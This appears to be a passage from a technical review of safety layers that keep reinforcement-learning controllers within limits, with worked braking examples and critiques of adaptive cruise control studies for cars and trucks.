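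The remedy is to ask whether the car will still have enough room at the next step. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a rule of this kind for a train approaching a stopping point. The train may accelerate only if:

gap ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

T is the longest time between decisions, A the acceleration, and B the braking. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the third is the stopping distance afterwards. If the policy in the braking example could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² during a step of 0.1 seconds, the layer would have to take over whenever the gap was below 4.85 metres. It would then brake at the gap of 4.4 metres, and the car would stop with 0.8 metres to spare. The robust action governor also checks one step ahead, but it makes the smallest correction that keeps the next state in the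 safe set for every disturbance within the bound.

### Four ways to build a layer

Designs differ in how they represent the safe set and in how much of the calculation they leave until the car is moving.

| Design | Needed beforehand | Computed while driving | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | A model, control limits, a disturbance bound, and a safety value for each point on a grid of states | A lookup | The car stays in the largest safe set the model allows | A wrong model, numerical errors, slow updates |
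| Control barrier function | A model and a function h that works within the brakes' limits | A small optimisation for the present step | The car stays where h is at least zero | Disturbances missing from the model, or no permitted action that satisfies the condition |
| Predictive safety filter | A model, and a small safe set with its own controller | A complete plan for the next few seconds | The car can always reach the small safe set | Prediction errors, or a solver that is too slow |
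| Layer with a learned model | Data about the effects of actions | A prediction and a correction | At best, a stated probability of staying within limits | Unfamiliar situations, or danger beyond the prediction |

The first three guarantees are absolute only if the model's assumptions hold. Hess and colleagues assume that the state is measured perfectly. If a sensor in the braking example overestimated the distance to the obstacle by half a metre, the switching layer would start braking 3.1 metres away and the car would hit the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s.

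### Reachability analysis

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* works backwards from harm to find the states in which the car cannot be guaranteed to avoid it. It treats control as a game in which one player chooses the car's actions to avoid a collision and the other chooses disturbances to cause one. For every state, a computer calculates how close the car will come to harm if both play as well as possible. This distance is the state's value, and the state is unsafe if the value is zero or less. In the braking example, which has no disturbances, the value at the start is 4.4 metres, the gap that would remain after immediate full braking.

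As the car drives, the layer looks up the value for the current state. It leaves the policy in control while the value is positive and switches to the best evasive action when the value reaches zero. Because the calculation finds the largest safe set, no other layer based on the same assumptions could safely wait longer to intervene.

The difficulty is the number of states. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) describes a simulated wheeled robot with only three state variables, two for position and one for direction. Its grid has 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million. A fourth variable with 100 values would increase that to more than 500 million. Adaptive cruise control can manage with three variables (the gap and the two cars' speeds), but a lane change among several vehicles needs many more. Hess and colleagues list several ways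 to reduce the computation, such as splitting the problem into smaller ones or using a finer grid only where needed.

Borquez also measured how delayed decisions affect collisions. In simulation, the robot moved at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles, which its controller was designed to ignore. A reachability layer supervised the controller and updated its decision every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Even with perfect sensing and an exact model, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs at each update interval were free of collisions.

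Borquez then enlarged the region that triggers the layer to include every state from which the robot could reach the unsafe states within one update. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 and reduced the median collision depth from 16–46 millimetres to 6–16 millimetres.

The paper includes a proof that the earlier trigger makes the robot safe, but the remaining crashes contradict it. The proof assumes that the evasive controller keeps the robot safe once it takes over, but the reachability calculation established this only for a controller that can adjust its action continuously. Borquez acknowledges that the method therefore gives no guarantee. A carmaker would do better to account for the time between decisions when first computing the safe set, as in the train rule.

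*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) also reports encouraging results on real hardware. A small four-rotor aircraft learned to fly by reinforcement learning under a reachability layer and never crashed, although the safety analysis treated the aircraft as a simple moving point. The layer also compares its model with new observations and intervenes when they cast too much doubt on the safety guarantee. When the experimenters introduced a strong external disturbance during flight, the aircraft retreated from it safely. Most layers lack such a check, so they can't detect when their model is wrong. The experiment covers one aircraft in a controlled setting and doesn't show how the method would perform in traffic.

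### Control barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. Its mathematical basis is Nagumo's theorem, which states that a car cannot leave the set where h is at least zero if h never decreases on the set's edge. A control barrier function extends this requirement to the inside of the set:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. In the braking example, α(h) = 2h. On the edge, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Further inside, the condition allows h to fall.

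Many actions may satisfy the condition, so the layer chooses the one closest to what the policy wanted. For the braking car, the optimisation is:

minimise (a − policy's acceleration)²
subject to a ≤ −5 + 10d/v − v and −5 ≤ a ≤ 5

Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the gap is 4 metres and the speed is 6 m/s. The first limit is about −4.3 m/s², so the layer brakes at 4.3 m/s² instead. With a single action, the layer only has to take the lower of these two accelerations. When a layer corrects steering and braking together, it solves a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits. Small quadratic programs are quick to solve. The limits are linear when the control has a linear effect on how the state changes, which is a good approximation for many vehicle models.

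Finding a valid h is much harder than using it, because the function has to account for the limits of the brakes and steering in every state of the set. Hess and colleagues report that researchers have used *sum-of-squares programming*, which searches for a suitable polynomial, for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The method usually needs a polynomial model of the vehicle. Engineers can also write h by hand, but the resulting set is often much smaller than necessary.

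The standard condition does not account for disturbances. A *robust* barrier function requires the inequality to hold for the worst disturbance within a bound, which makes the layer intervene earlier, but the bound still has to be right. If the road is wet and the brakes in the example can deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 6 metres to stop. The switching layer starts braking at 3.6 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at 3.8 m/s. With the barrier layer, the car still hits the obstacle, but at about 2 m/s, because earlier braking has already slowed it. Gentle early braking therefore gives some protection against a wrong model, but it does not restore the guarantee.

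There may also be no permitted action that satisfies the condition. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for systems whose behaviour is very uncertain at first. Its controller explores to gather data that makes the condition solvable again, and the paper proves that this works if the controller takes measurements often enough. This approach would be hard to justify in traffic, because the controller tries out actions when none has a safety guarantee.

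A cut-in can cause the same problem even with an accurate model. If another car moves in 2 metres ahead, the solver may find no valid action when the car most needs one. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common solution, *soft constraints*, which let the solver violate a condition but impose a large penalty for doing so. In convex problems, a large enough penalty gives the same answer as the strict condition whenever the strict condition can be met. When it can't be met, the solver still returns an action, which would be hard braking if the penalty is suitable.

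### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs only a small, simple safe set beforehand, called the *terminal safe set*, because it extends this set by planning. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's action, respects all limits, and ends with the vehicle in the terminal safe set. It applies the first action and plans again at the next step. If the policy's action can begin such a sequence, the filter leaves it unchanged.

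In the version that Hess and colleagues apply to the braking car, the terminal set contains the states in which the car has stopped before the obstacle. The filter plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds. The car can lose at most 7.5 m/s in that time, so the plan is long enough for it to stop from its initial speed of 6 m/s. The filter lets the policy continue almost as long as the switching layer does, and it doesn't require calculating the full safe set.

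The planning horizon limits which states the filter can accept. A car travelling at 8 m/s needs 1.6 seconds to stop, so this filter would find no valid plan even if the obstacle were 100 metres away. At 30 m/s the car needs six seconds, or 120 steps. Longer plans take more computing time, and the filter must finish each one before the next action is due. The problem is still a quadratic program for a linear model with simple limits, but it becomes harder to solve for a more realistic nonlinear vehicle model, where Hess and colleagues identify worst-case computing time and solver reliability as challenges.

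The filter guarantees safety by always having a valid plan to follow. If a valid plan exists now and the model is correct, the rest of that plan will still be valid at the next step, and the terminal set's controller can take over when it ends. The filter can therefore fall back on the old plan if it doesn't find a better one. The guarantee fails if the car does not end up where the plan predicted, so robust versions of the filter allow for such errors by tightening the limits. For example, if the predicted position could be wrong by half a metre, every plan has to stop at least half a metre short of the obstacle.

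An early version, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), handled linear systems with added uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a simpler related method, *model predictive shielding*. It simulates a fixed backup policy, such as full braking in the current lane, from the state the proposed action would lead to. If the simulated vehicle stays safe, the learned policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. This avoids searching for a plan, but it may reject an action that a better evasive manoeuvre would have made safe.

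### Layers with learned models

All three of these designs need a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. An influential alternative learns the necessary part from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a neural network to predict how an action will change a *safety signal*, such as the distance to an obstacle, over one step:

next signal ≈ present signal + g × action

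The network calculates the sensitivity g from the current state. Since the action enters the formula linearly, the layer can calculate the smallest correction directly. Dalal and colleagues implement this in three lines of code, and it takes almost no computation. The direct calculation is valid if at most one limit matters at a time, for instance because one obstacle is closer than the rest.

Suppose a policy chooses a car's speed directly, and the car must stay at least half a metre from an obstacle. The gap is one metre, each time step is 0.1 seconds, and the policy chooses 6 m/s. The model predicts a gap of 0.4 metres, so the layer reduces the speed to 5 m/s, which leaves exactly half a metre. At the next step, the only acceptable speed is zero. To stop that quickly, the car would have to brake at 50 m/s², about ten times what the brakes in the earlier example could deliver.

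Dalal and colleagues account for inertia by leaving some slack in the limit. A little slack may be enough for a small simulated object. But a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 3.6 metres to stop from 6 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s, so any fixed slack will be dangerous at high speed or wasteful at low speed. The formula also has no separate term for the distance a car covers when it isn't accelerating, which makes it a poor fit for a cruise controller that commands acceleration.

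Dalal and colleagues report that, in their simulations, the policy never violated a limit during training and learned faster than it did without the layer. The violation count excludes the earlier stage in which they collected data to train the safety model. For each task, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode whenever it broke a limit. For a real car, that data would have to come from a simulator or existing logs, each of which has its own weaknesses.

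The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich offers companies a layer of this general type. According to its product sheet, *Safety Layer for Learning-based Controllers*, the layer fits onto existing controllers, changes only unsafe actions, adapts when the system's behaviour changes, and keeps to limits with "statistical guarantees". The sheet does not give a probability or the conditions under which the guarantees hold.

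Fraunhofer IKS's *How constraint-aware models can make industrial operations safe and efficient* describes a wrapper that predicts the next state and, if that state would be unsafe, searches for an alternative action within the limits. A separate monitor looks for situations unlike those in the training data and calls a supervisor, which could be a rule-based system, a safe stop or a person. In driver assistance, a person would often be too slow, since the braking car reached its last safe moment after 0.73 seconds.

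*Towards Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günneman, 2023) sets out the theory for a layer that uses many possible models of a limit instead of one. If the models' predictions differ, the data are not enough to determine what will happen, and the layer can account for this uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues) combines a similar group of learned models with predictive planning, which addresses the danger of looking only one step ahead.

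A probabilistic guarantee has to be extremely strong to be useful in a car. If a layer keeps within its limits with a probability of 99.9% at each step, and every step carries the same risk, it would break a limit about 36 times an hour at ten steps per second. Reducing this to once in 50,000 hours would require a violation probability of about one in 1.8 billion per step. This calculation is pessimistic because real risk is concentrated in the few moments when the car is close to a limit, but a guarantee still has to state both its probability and the period it covers to be meaningful.

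Feng and colleagues keep a hand-written model and learn only its unknown constants. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are the unknown constants. Before the train runs, an engineer proves that the layer is safe for any values within given bounds. The train then narrows the bounds by measuring its own acceleration. Suppose the maximum braking command is 5 m/s². If θ is known only to be at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.5, the train is guaranteed to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 7.2 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If measurements later raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the one on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to at most 4.1 metres.

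The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. The method relies on a correct description of that noise and on θ and φ staying constant. If a car learned on dry asphalt that its brakes were strong and then drove onto ice, its bounds would be wrong. Another of Feng and colleagues' examples allows an unknown track slope to vary with position, but it assumes a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and road friction can change within a metre.

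### The cost of a small safe set

If the safe set is too large, it includes states from which the car can't avoid a crash, so the guarantee is false. Making the set too small keeps the car safe but hurts its performance, because the layer keeps overriding good actions.

Car following shows how severe this can be. Suppose a policy has learned to follow at a headway of 1.5 seconds, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. With the RSS values used earlier, the layer would not need to intervene in steady traffic if the car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s². If only 3 m/s² is guaranteed, the minimum gap is more than twice the one the policy has learned to keep. The layer would then overrule the policy almost constantly, so it would in effect determine how the car drives.

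Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set but can handle only a few variables. A predictive filter enlarges a small safe set but needs more computing time in the car. Hess and colleagues also mention work that uses reachability analysis to enlarge the safe set of a hand-written barrier function, though this brings in the computing demands of reachability analysis.

### Switching and chattering

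A switching layer can keep a car safe but still make it jerk. When the braking car is on the edge of the safe set, full braking keeps it there. If a measurement error makes the gap look five centimetres longer, the car appears to be back inside the set, so the layer returns control to the policy, which releases the brakes. At the next step the car is over the edge, and the layer brakes fully again. This rapid alternation, called *chattering*, is uncomfortable, wears out equipment and could confuse the driver behind.

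One solution is to keep the backup controller active for a minimum time. Holding full braking for one second would prevent most of the chattering, but it would also slow the car by 5 m/s (18 km/h) each time. A shorter hold gives the policy more control but allows more chattering.

A barrier function avoids the abrupt switch, and the designer can choose how early it acts. If the margin h may shrink by at most κh per second, the layer in the braking example starts to intervene at a gap of:

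d = v²/10 + v/κ

| κ | Gap at which the layer intervenes at 6 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 m |
| 2 | 6.6 m |
| 5 | 4.8 m |
| 10 | 4.2 m |

With κ = 1, the layer would brake from the start of the run, 8 metres away. With κ = 10, it would intervene later and brake almost as abruptly as the switching layer. A smoother ride therefore restricts the policy more, even when the safe set is as large as possible.

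Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, avoid corrections by letting the policy choose only from a list of controllers that engineers have already checked. In simulations of a hovering quadcopter, they report that the policy improved performance and all the policies they evaluated stayed safe. For adaptive cruise control, the list might contain several following styles, each with its own proof, but the policy could not learn a style outside the list. The paper's proof gives each controller its own safe set, and does not show that the quadcopter stays in a common set when the policy switches between controllers.

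## Does a safety layer keep adaptive cruise control safe while it learns?

In simulation, a safety layer keeps adaptive cruise control safe while it learns, provided the vehicle in front brakes no harder than the layer's designers assumed. Two research groups have used RL to train cruise controllers under a safety layer, one for a car and one for a truck, and both report that the layer prevented every violation during training. Both also assumed that the vehicle in front would brake gently. If it makes an emergency stop, simple arithmetic shows that the car can crash even when the layer works as designed.

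### The car-following model

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, describe the car study, a joint project of the University of Michigan and Ford. Their layer predicts the next half second with three equations:

d′ = d + 0.5Δv + 0.125(w − u)
Δv′ = Δv + 0.5(w − u)
v′ = v + 0.5u

Here d is the gap in metres, v is the car's own speed, and Δv is the front car's speed minus v, so Δv is negative when the gap is closing. The policy and the layer control u, the car's own acceleration. The model treats w, the front car's acceleration, as a disturbance outside their control. Primes mark the values half a second later.

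| Quantity | Permitted or assumed range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Headway time | 1 to 2 s | The safety requirement |
| Own acceleration | −3 to 3 m/s² | Passenger comfort |
| Front car's acceleration | −1.5 to 1.5 m/s² | An ordinary city driving cycle |

Below 5 m/s the headway rule becomes a gap of 5 to 10 metres, since a headway time means little when the car has almost stopped. The two-second upper limit has more to do with traffic flow than with danger, but a car that falls too far back also violates the study's requirement. A violation in the results therefore doesn't necessarily mean the car was following too closely.

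### Working backwards from a violation

The layer needs a safe set, and Li and colleagues find it by computing its opposite, the *unrecoverable* states. They start with X₀, which contains every state that already breaks the headway rule. They then add states in rounds:

Xₖ = X₀, plus every state from which, whatever u the car chooses, some permitted w leads into Xₖ₋₁

X₁ therefore adds the states from which the front car can force a violation within one step, X₂ adds those from which it can force one within two steps, and so on, so each set contains the one before. The safe set consists of all states outside these sets, and it is the largest that the model and its limits allow.

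Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 21 metres behind another car travelling at 15 m/s. The headway is 1.05 seconds, so the car is obeying the rule. The table shows what happens if it brakes as hard as it is allowed to, at 3 m/s², while the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s².

| Time | Gap | Own speed | Front car's speed | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 1.05 s |
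| 0.5 s | 18.7 m | 18.5 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 1.01 s |
| 1.0 s | 16.8 m | 17.0 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 0.99 s |

Braking less would make things worse, so the starting state belongs to X₂ but not to X₁. A layer that checked only one step ahead would accept that state and then be unable to prevent the violation.

Because the equations are linear, each unrecoverable set is a collection of flat-sided shapes. Before the car drives, software computes these sets by shifting, shrinking and combining the shapes directly, instead of checking states one at a time on a grid as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

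### Correcting an action

While the car is moving, the layer solves a small optimisation at every step:

minimise (u − policy's acceleration)²
subject to −3 ≤ u ≤ 3, and the next state lies in the safe set for every w from −1.5 to 1.5

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and the policy's chosen action is to hold speed. If the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s², the gap will shrink to 19.8 metres in half a second, slightly less than the 20 metres needed at that speed. The layer therefore brakes at 0.3 m/s², which is the smallest change that keeps the headway at one second and which a passenger would hardly notice.

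With several forbidden shapes, the calculation is harder than the quadratic program in a typical barrier-function layer. The next state has to lie outside every shape, which means beyond at least one face of each. The solver has to choose those faces as well as an acceleration, which makes the problem a *mixed-integer* quadratic program. Solving it took about 30 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a 3.5 GHz processor. That is quick for a half-second step, but it would take up almost a third of a 0.1-second step in a cruise controller. A car also needs a limit on the longest solution time, which an average does not provide.

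### The training loop

The policy starts as a conventional controller that aims for a headway of 2.5 seconds, and RL has to reduce this to 1.5 seconds. The reward is minus the squared error in headway. Below 5 m/s, it is minus the squared difference between the gap and 7.5 metres. This keeps the same target but penalises a given error 25 times as much.

Training consists of 30-second drives. For each one, the simulator picks a random piece of the driving cycle for the front car and starts the learner in a safe state. At every step:

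1. The learner usually picks the acceleration with the highest estimated return from a fixed list, and sometimes picks one at random.
2. The layer passes on that acceleration or the nearest safe one, which need not be on the list.
3. The simulator moves both cars, and the learner receives the reward.
4. The learner stores the result under the acceleration it proposed, even if the layer changed it.

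After a batch of drives, the stored results retrain the neural network that estimates returns.

### Results for the car

Li and colleagues ran the training 20 times with the layer and 20 times without it. With the layer, the car did not break the headway rule in any episode. Without it, the car often broke the rule early in training, and the trained policy still sometimes broke it in a validation drive. The policy trained with the layer had no violations in validation, but the layer was still on, so this does not show that the policy had become safe by itself.

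The early contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The starting controller aimed for a gap of 2.5 seconds, but the rule forbids anything above two, and Li and colleagues attribute the high initial violation rate to this mismatch. Many of the early violations were therefore cars following too far back, which is not the danger that worries people about RL on the road. The study does not report how often either version came too close, or how many crashes the layer prevented.

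The lack of violations with the layer is also not very surprising. The front car's speeds in training came from the same driving cycle that supplied the limit of 1.5 m/s², so the front car never exceeded that limit. The simulated cars also appear to have followed the same equations that the layer uses. Under those conditions the proof already rules out a violation, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the proof.

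### An emergency stop

The driving cycle, FTP-75, is a standard record of speeds in typical American city driving, which seldom includes hard braking. One check is to let the front car brake at 8 m/s², the value for hard braking in the earlier RSS example. This value is an assumption and does not come from the study.

The layer accepts a state in which both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The follower may brake at only 3 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 3) = 66.7 metres. To avoid a collision, it would need a gap of about 42 metres, but it has only 20. The table leaves out any delay before the follower brakes fully, and a delay would lengthen its stopping distance.

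| Time | Gap | Follower's speed | Front car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 17.5 m | 17.0 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 10.0 m | 14.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 4.4 m | 12.5 m/s | 0 |
| 2.9 s | 0 | 11.4 m/s | 0 |

The follower hits a stationary car at 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. After one second the headway is 1.03 seconds, which still satisfies the rule, but no acceleration within the layer's limits can satisfy it at the next step. From then on the optimisation has no solution, and the 2021 paper does not specify what the layer should do then.

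Raising the assumed limit on the front car's braking to 8 m/s² would not solve the problem. With its own braking limited to 3 m/s², the follower would need a gap of almost 42 metres at 20 m/s. That is a headway of 2.08 seconds, which exceeds the two-second maximum. Steady following above about 19 m/s would break one requirement or the other, and the recursion would find no safe state. Designers could at least see from this result that their requirements conflict.

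The comfort limit is the easier one to change. If the follower could also brake at 8 m/s² and started half a second late, it would stop with ten metres to spare. At 6 m/s², it would have less than two metres to spare. A designer could keep 3 m/s² as the policy's normal limit and let the layer brake at full strength, though the car would occasionally stop harshly. As the layer stands, the driver or a separate emergency braking system, neither of which the proof covers, would have to prevent this crash.

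### Ten steps, and measurements without errors

The proof applies to a safe set computed with infinitely many rounds of the recursion. Li and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, which cover five seconds of driving, and do not report whether the set had stopped changing. A successor paper, *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), proves that a set computed for k steps ensures that some control can keep the system safe for those k steps, but does not guarantee safety beyond them.

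For most car following, ten steps are probably enough. The following car is allowed to brake twice as hard as the car in front is assumed to, so it soon stops closing the gap. This takes longer when the speed difference is large. Suppose a car at 18 m/s cuts in 56.5 metres ahead of one at 30 m/s. If the following car brakes at 3 m/s² and the car in front at 1.5 m/s², the headway is still 1.02 seconds after ten steps, but it falls below the minimum, to 0.98 seconds, on the eleventh. If the minimum headway is the only constraint, a ten-step set accepts the initial state, yet the layer cannot find an acceleration that leads to another acceptable state. In this example the car breaks the headway rule by a fraction of a metre, but the error matters more for vehicles with weak brakes, which take longer to recover.

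The layer also needs exact measurements. Its disturbance allowance covers changes in relative speed of up to 0.75 m/s per step, all due to the front car's acceleration, so a 1 m/s error in measured relative speed would exceed it. The study includes no allowance for measurement error, and adding one would shrink the safe set. The study also assumes that the car produces the commanded acceleration immediately and holds it for half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels ten metres.

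### Later versions of the governor

The 2022 version can handle a model with uncertain constants because it computes the safe set for every combination of constants within given limits. This would be useful for a vehicle of unknown weight. A braking force that slows a five-ton truck at 3 m/s² slows a ten-ton truck at only 1.5 m/s², so the error grows with the braking command. A fixed allowance like the one for the front car would be too large for gentle braking and too small for hard braking.

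Li and colleagues also note that safety-critical software may need certification, which is difficult for a program that solves an optimisation at every step. They propose training a neural network to imitate the layer's corrected actions, so that the car no longer needs the solver. The network is faster, but it may break the limits slightly, and engineers would have to verify a second neural network instead of a mathematical rule.

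*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a governor that switches to a backup controller whenever the optimisation has no solution and keeps it in control until one exists again. The system may temporarily leave the precomputed set, provided the backup controller breaks no limits and eventually brings it back. This makes suitable sets easier to find and store. The proof still requires every disturbance to stay within its bound, so it would not cover the emergency stop above, where even the maximum permitted braking cannot prevent a crash.

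The two successor papers improve the theory, but neither tests a car. The first controls a weight on a spring that must land softly, and the second controls a system with two state variables and one input. The 2021 simulation remains the main evidence on cruise control from this line of work.

### A barrier function for trucks

Trucks make the problem harder because they brake less well and their weight changes with the load. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, trained a cruise controller for a simulated truck weighing 5 to 10 tons. The team, from Clemson University and the transmission maker Allison Transmission, mainly wanted to save fuel. The policy chooses the wheel torque and whether to change gear, but the safety layer corrects only the torque.

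The layer's barrier function is the gap minus a fixed minimum, h = z − z₀. Torque does not change the gap directly. It changes the acceleration, which changes the speed, which changes the gap. The layer therefore puts its condition on the second rate of change of h:

a(lead) − a(truck) ≥ −k₁(z − z₀) − k₂(v(lead) − v(truck))

Rearranged, this gives the highest acceleration the truck may use:

a(truck) ≤ a(lead) + k₁(z − z₀) + k₂(v(lead) − v(truck))

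The truck may accelerate more when the gap is long and must slow down when it is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Hailemichael and colleagues set k₁ to 0.2 and k₂ to 5. Suppose the gap is 20 metres longer than the minimum and the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed. If both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, the truck may accelerate at up to 4 m/s². If the truck is closing in at 2 m/s, it must brake at 6 m/s² or more.

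Checking this condition requires the acceleration of the vehicle in front, which the simulator supplies exactly. A real truck would have to estimate it from changes in the measured speed, with some noise and delay. To convert the acceleration into torque, the layer also needs the truck's weight and the slope of the road. The action governor only needs a bound on the acceleration of the vehicle in front, but it has to allow for the worst case within that bound at every step.

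### What the truck's brakes can deliver

A condition that requires braking at 6 m/s² is useless if the brakes can't provide it. Basic barrier functions of this kind assume unlimited control, so Hailemichael and colleagues add a check before training. They simulate the heaviest truck at its highest speed on the steepest downhill slope, with the policy requesting maximum torque while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the team assumes it can. Whenever the condition requires more than the truck can deliver, the simulation applies the truck's limit. If the gap stays above the minimum, they accept k₁ and k₂. Otherwise they choose new values and repeat the simulation.

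This test is sensible, but it depends on having found the worst case. A truck that starts at a lower speed but much closer to the vehicle ahead could be in more danger than one at top speed with a long gap. The action governor's recursion covers every state at once, which is its main advantage over a single simulated drive.

The choice of k₁ and k₂ strongly affects when the layer acts. Suppose a truck approaches a stationary vehicle at a steady 20 m/s. The table gives the distance above the minimum gap at which each version of the group's layer would first command deceleration, calculated from the published conditions.

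| Study | Condition | Layer first intervenes at |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (2023) | k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 5 | 500 m |
| Driver assistance (2023) | k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 2 | 50 m |
| Optimised barrier (2024) | Based on stopping distance | About 100 m |

According to the group's 2024 paper, the loaded truck can brake at no more than 2.27 m/s², so it needs 88 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The first version of the condition would start braking far earlier than necessary, at a distance beyond the simulated sensor's 350-metre range. The second would start too late for a heavily loaded truck. Even at that study's limit of 10 tons, a truck with the same brakes would need roughly 70 metres to stop, and the condition would soon require braking of about 6 m/s². The third version would start braking at close to the distance the truck needs.

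### Fuel use and safety in the truck study

The cruise control study is more informative than most because it compares a policy that has a safety layer with one trained with penalties but no safety layer. The second policy lost 1 point whenever it came closer than the minimum gap and 10 points for a crash. The study also tested a conventional controller with fixed rules. All three controllers drove a 9-ton truck behind a vehicle that followed European driving cycles not used in training.

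| Controller | Motorway fuel economy | Motorway mean gap | City fuel economy | City mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.6 mpg | 95 m | 6.8 mpg | 42 m |
| RL with safety layer | 9.3 mpg | 74 m | 7.35 mpg | 39 m |
| RL with penalties | 9.31 mpg | 73 m | 7.38 mpg | 38 m |

Both RL policies got about 8% more miles per gallon than the conventional controller, mainly by staying in higher gears. The conventional controller used a map of the engine's fuel consumption to pick the best gear at each moment, while the RL policies learned good gears from experience. The improvement held across the range of weights, from 10.9% at 5 tons to 7.6% at 10 tons.

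The two RL policies had almost the same fuel economy and following distance, so the layer barely affected performance. The fuel saving came from RL, not the layer. The layer helped during training, when the truck using it never crashed or came closer than the minimum gap. Hailemichael and colleagues do not report how often the policy trained with penalties crashed while it learned, so the study shows that the layer prevented crashes but not how many.

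The paper reports one figure for each result, with no spread across repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.03 miles per gallon between the two RL policies could easily be due to chance. It leaves measurement noise and less regular traffic for future work.

### A distracted driver and a less cautious layer

In a companion study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023), the driver still operates the accelerator and the policy decides how to carry out each request. A simulated distracted driver starts 350 metres behind another vehicle, ignores how fast the gap is closing until it falls below 50 metres, and crashes. With the policy and the safety layer in place, the same driver does not crash, even though the policy has had only a few training episodes and is still exploring.

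That result is closer to what people want from driver assistance than a perfect score on a headway rule, because the layer corrects two sources of danger at once. However, it covers only one kind of distraction and one traffic pattern. With an attentive driver, the assisted truck travelled 6.3% further per gallon and followed the driver's requests more accurately. By then the policy mostly stayed inside the permitted region, and the layer made few, small corrections. According to the paper, uncertainty in the layer's model still has to be dealt with.

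In *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024) try to make the safety layer less restrictive. They calculate which combinations of gap and speed allow the truck to avoid a collision when both vehicles brake as hard as they can, then fit the barrier function to those combinations. They use one formula when the truck could stop within the gap even if the vehicle ahead were stationary, and a stricter one when avoiding a collision depends on that vehicle continuing to move.

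In training, the new layer allowed faster approaches than the old type and led to higher rewards. The truck, now weighing up to 12 tons, never came closer than two metres to the vehicle ahead. In a separate test cycle, it travelled 7.6% further per gallon than with a conventional controller.

The larger safe set assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s². The loaded truck can brake slightly harder, at 2.27 m/s², so under that assumption it can always match the braking of the vehicle in front. The safe set therefore includes a truck travelling at 20 m/s just two metres behind a car at the same speed. If the car braked at 8 m/s², the truck would need 63 metres more than the car to stop. Even if the car braked at 3 m/s², which is ordinary firm braking, the truck would need 21 metres more.

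The action governor requires a headway of one second regardless of what the front car is assumed to do. In the truck studies, the policy usually kept much longer gaps than the layer required, because the reward or the simulated driver favoured them. Making a layer less restrictive improves it only if the assumption about the vehicle ahead is sound. For a truck with weak brakes, a realistic assumption would require much longer following distances.

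### From simulation to hardware

All four cruise control and driver-assistance experiments took place in simulation. Hardware tests on other systems fill part of this gap. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) demonstrates RL with a safety filter in simulation and on a small four-rotor aircraft, where real motors and air currents differ from any model. The filter also returns the aircraft to a safe state after each training episode, but nobody can reset traffic on a road this way.

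*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tests a safety filter on a real car, with a human driver in place of the learning policy. The driver tried to race around an oval track while the filter corrected the steering and speed, and the car stayed within the track's edges. The filter slowed the car before a bend rather than waiting until it was about to leave the track. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds. In one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the same inputs without the filter, the car went off the track.

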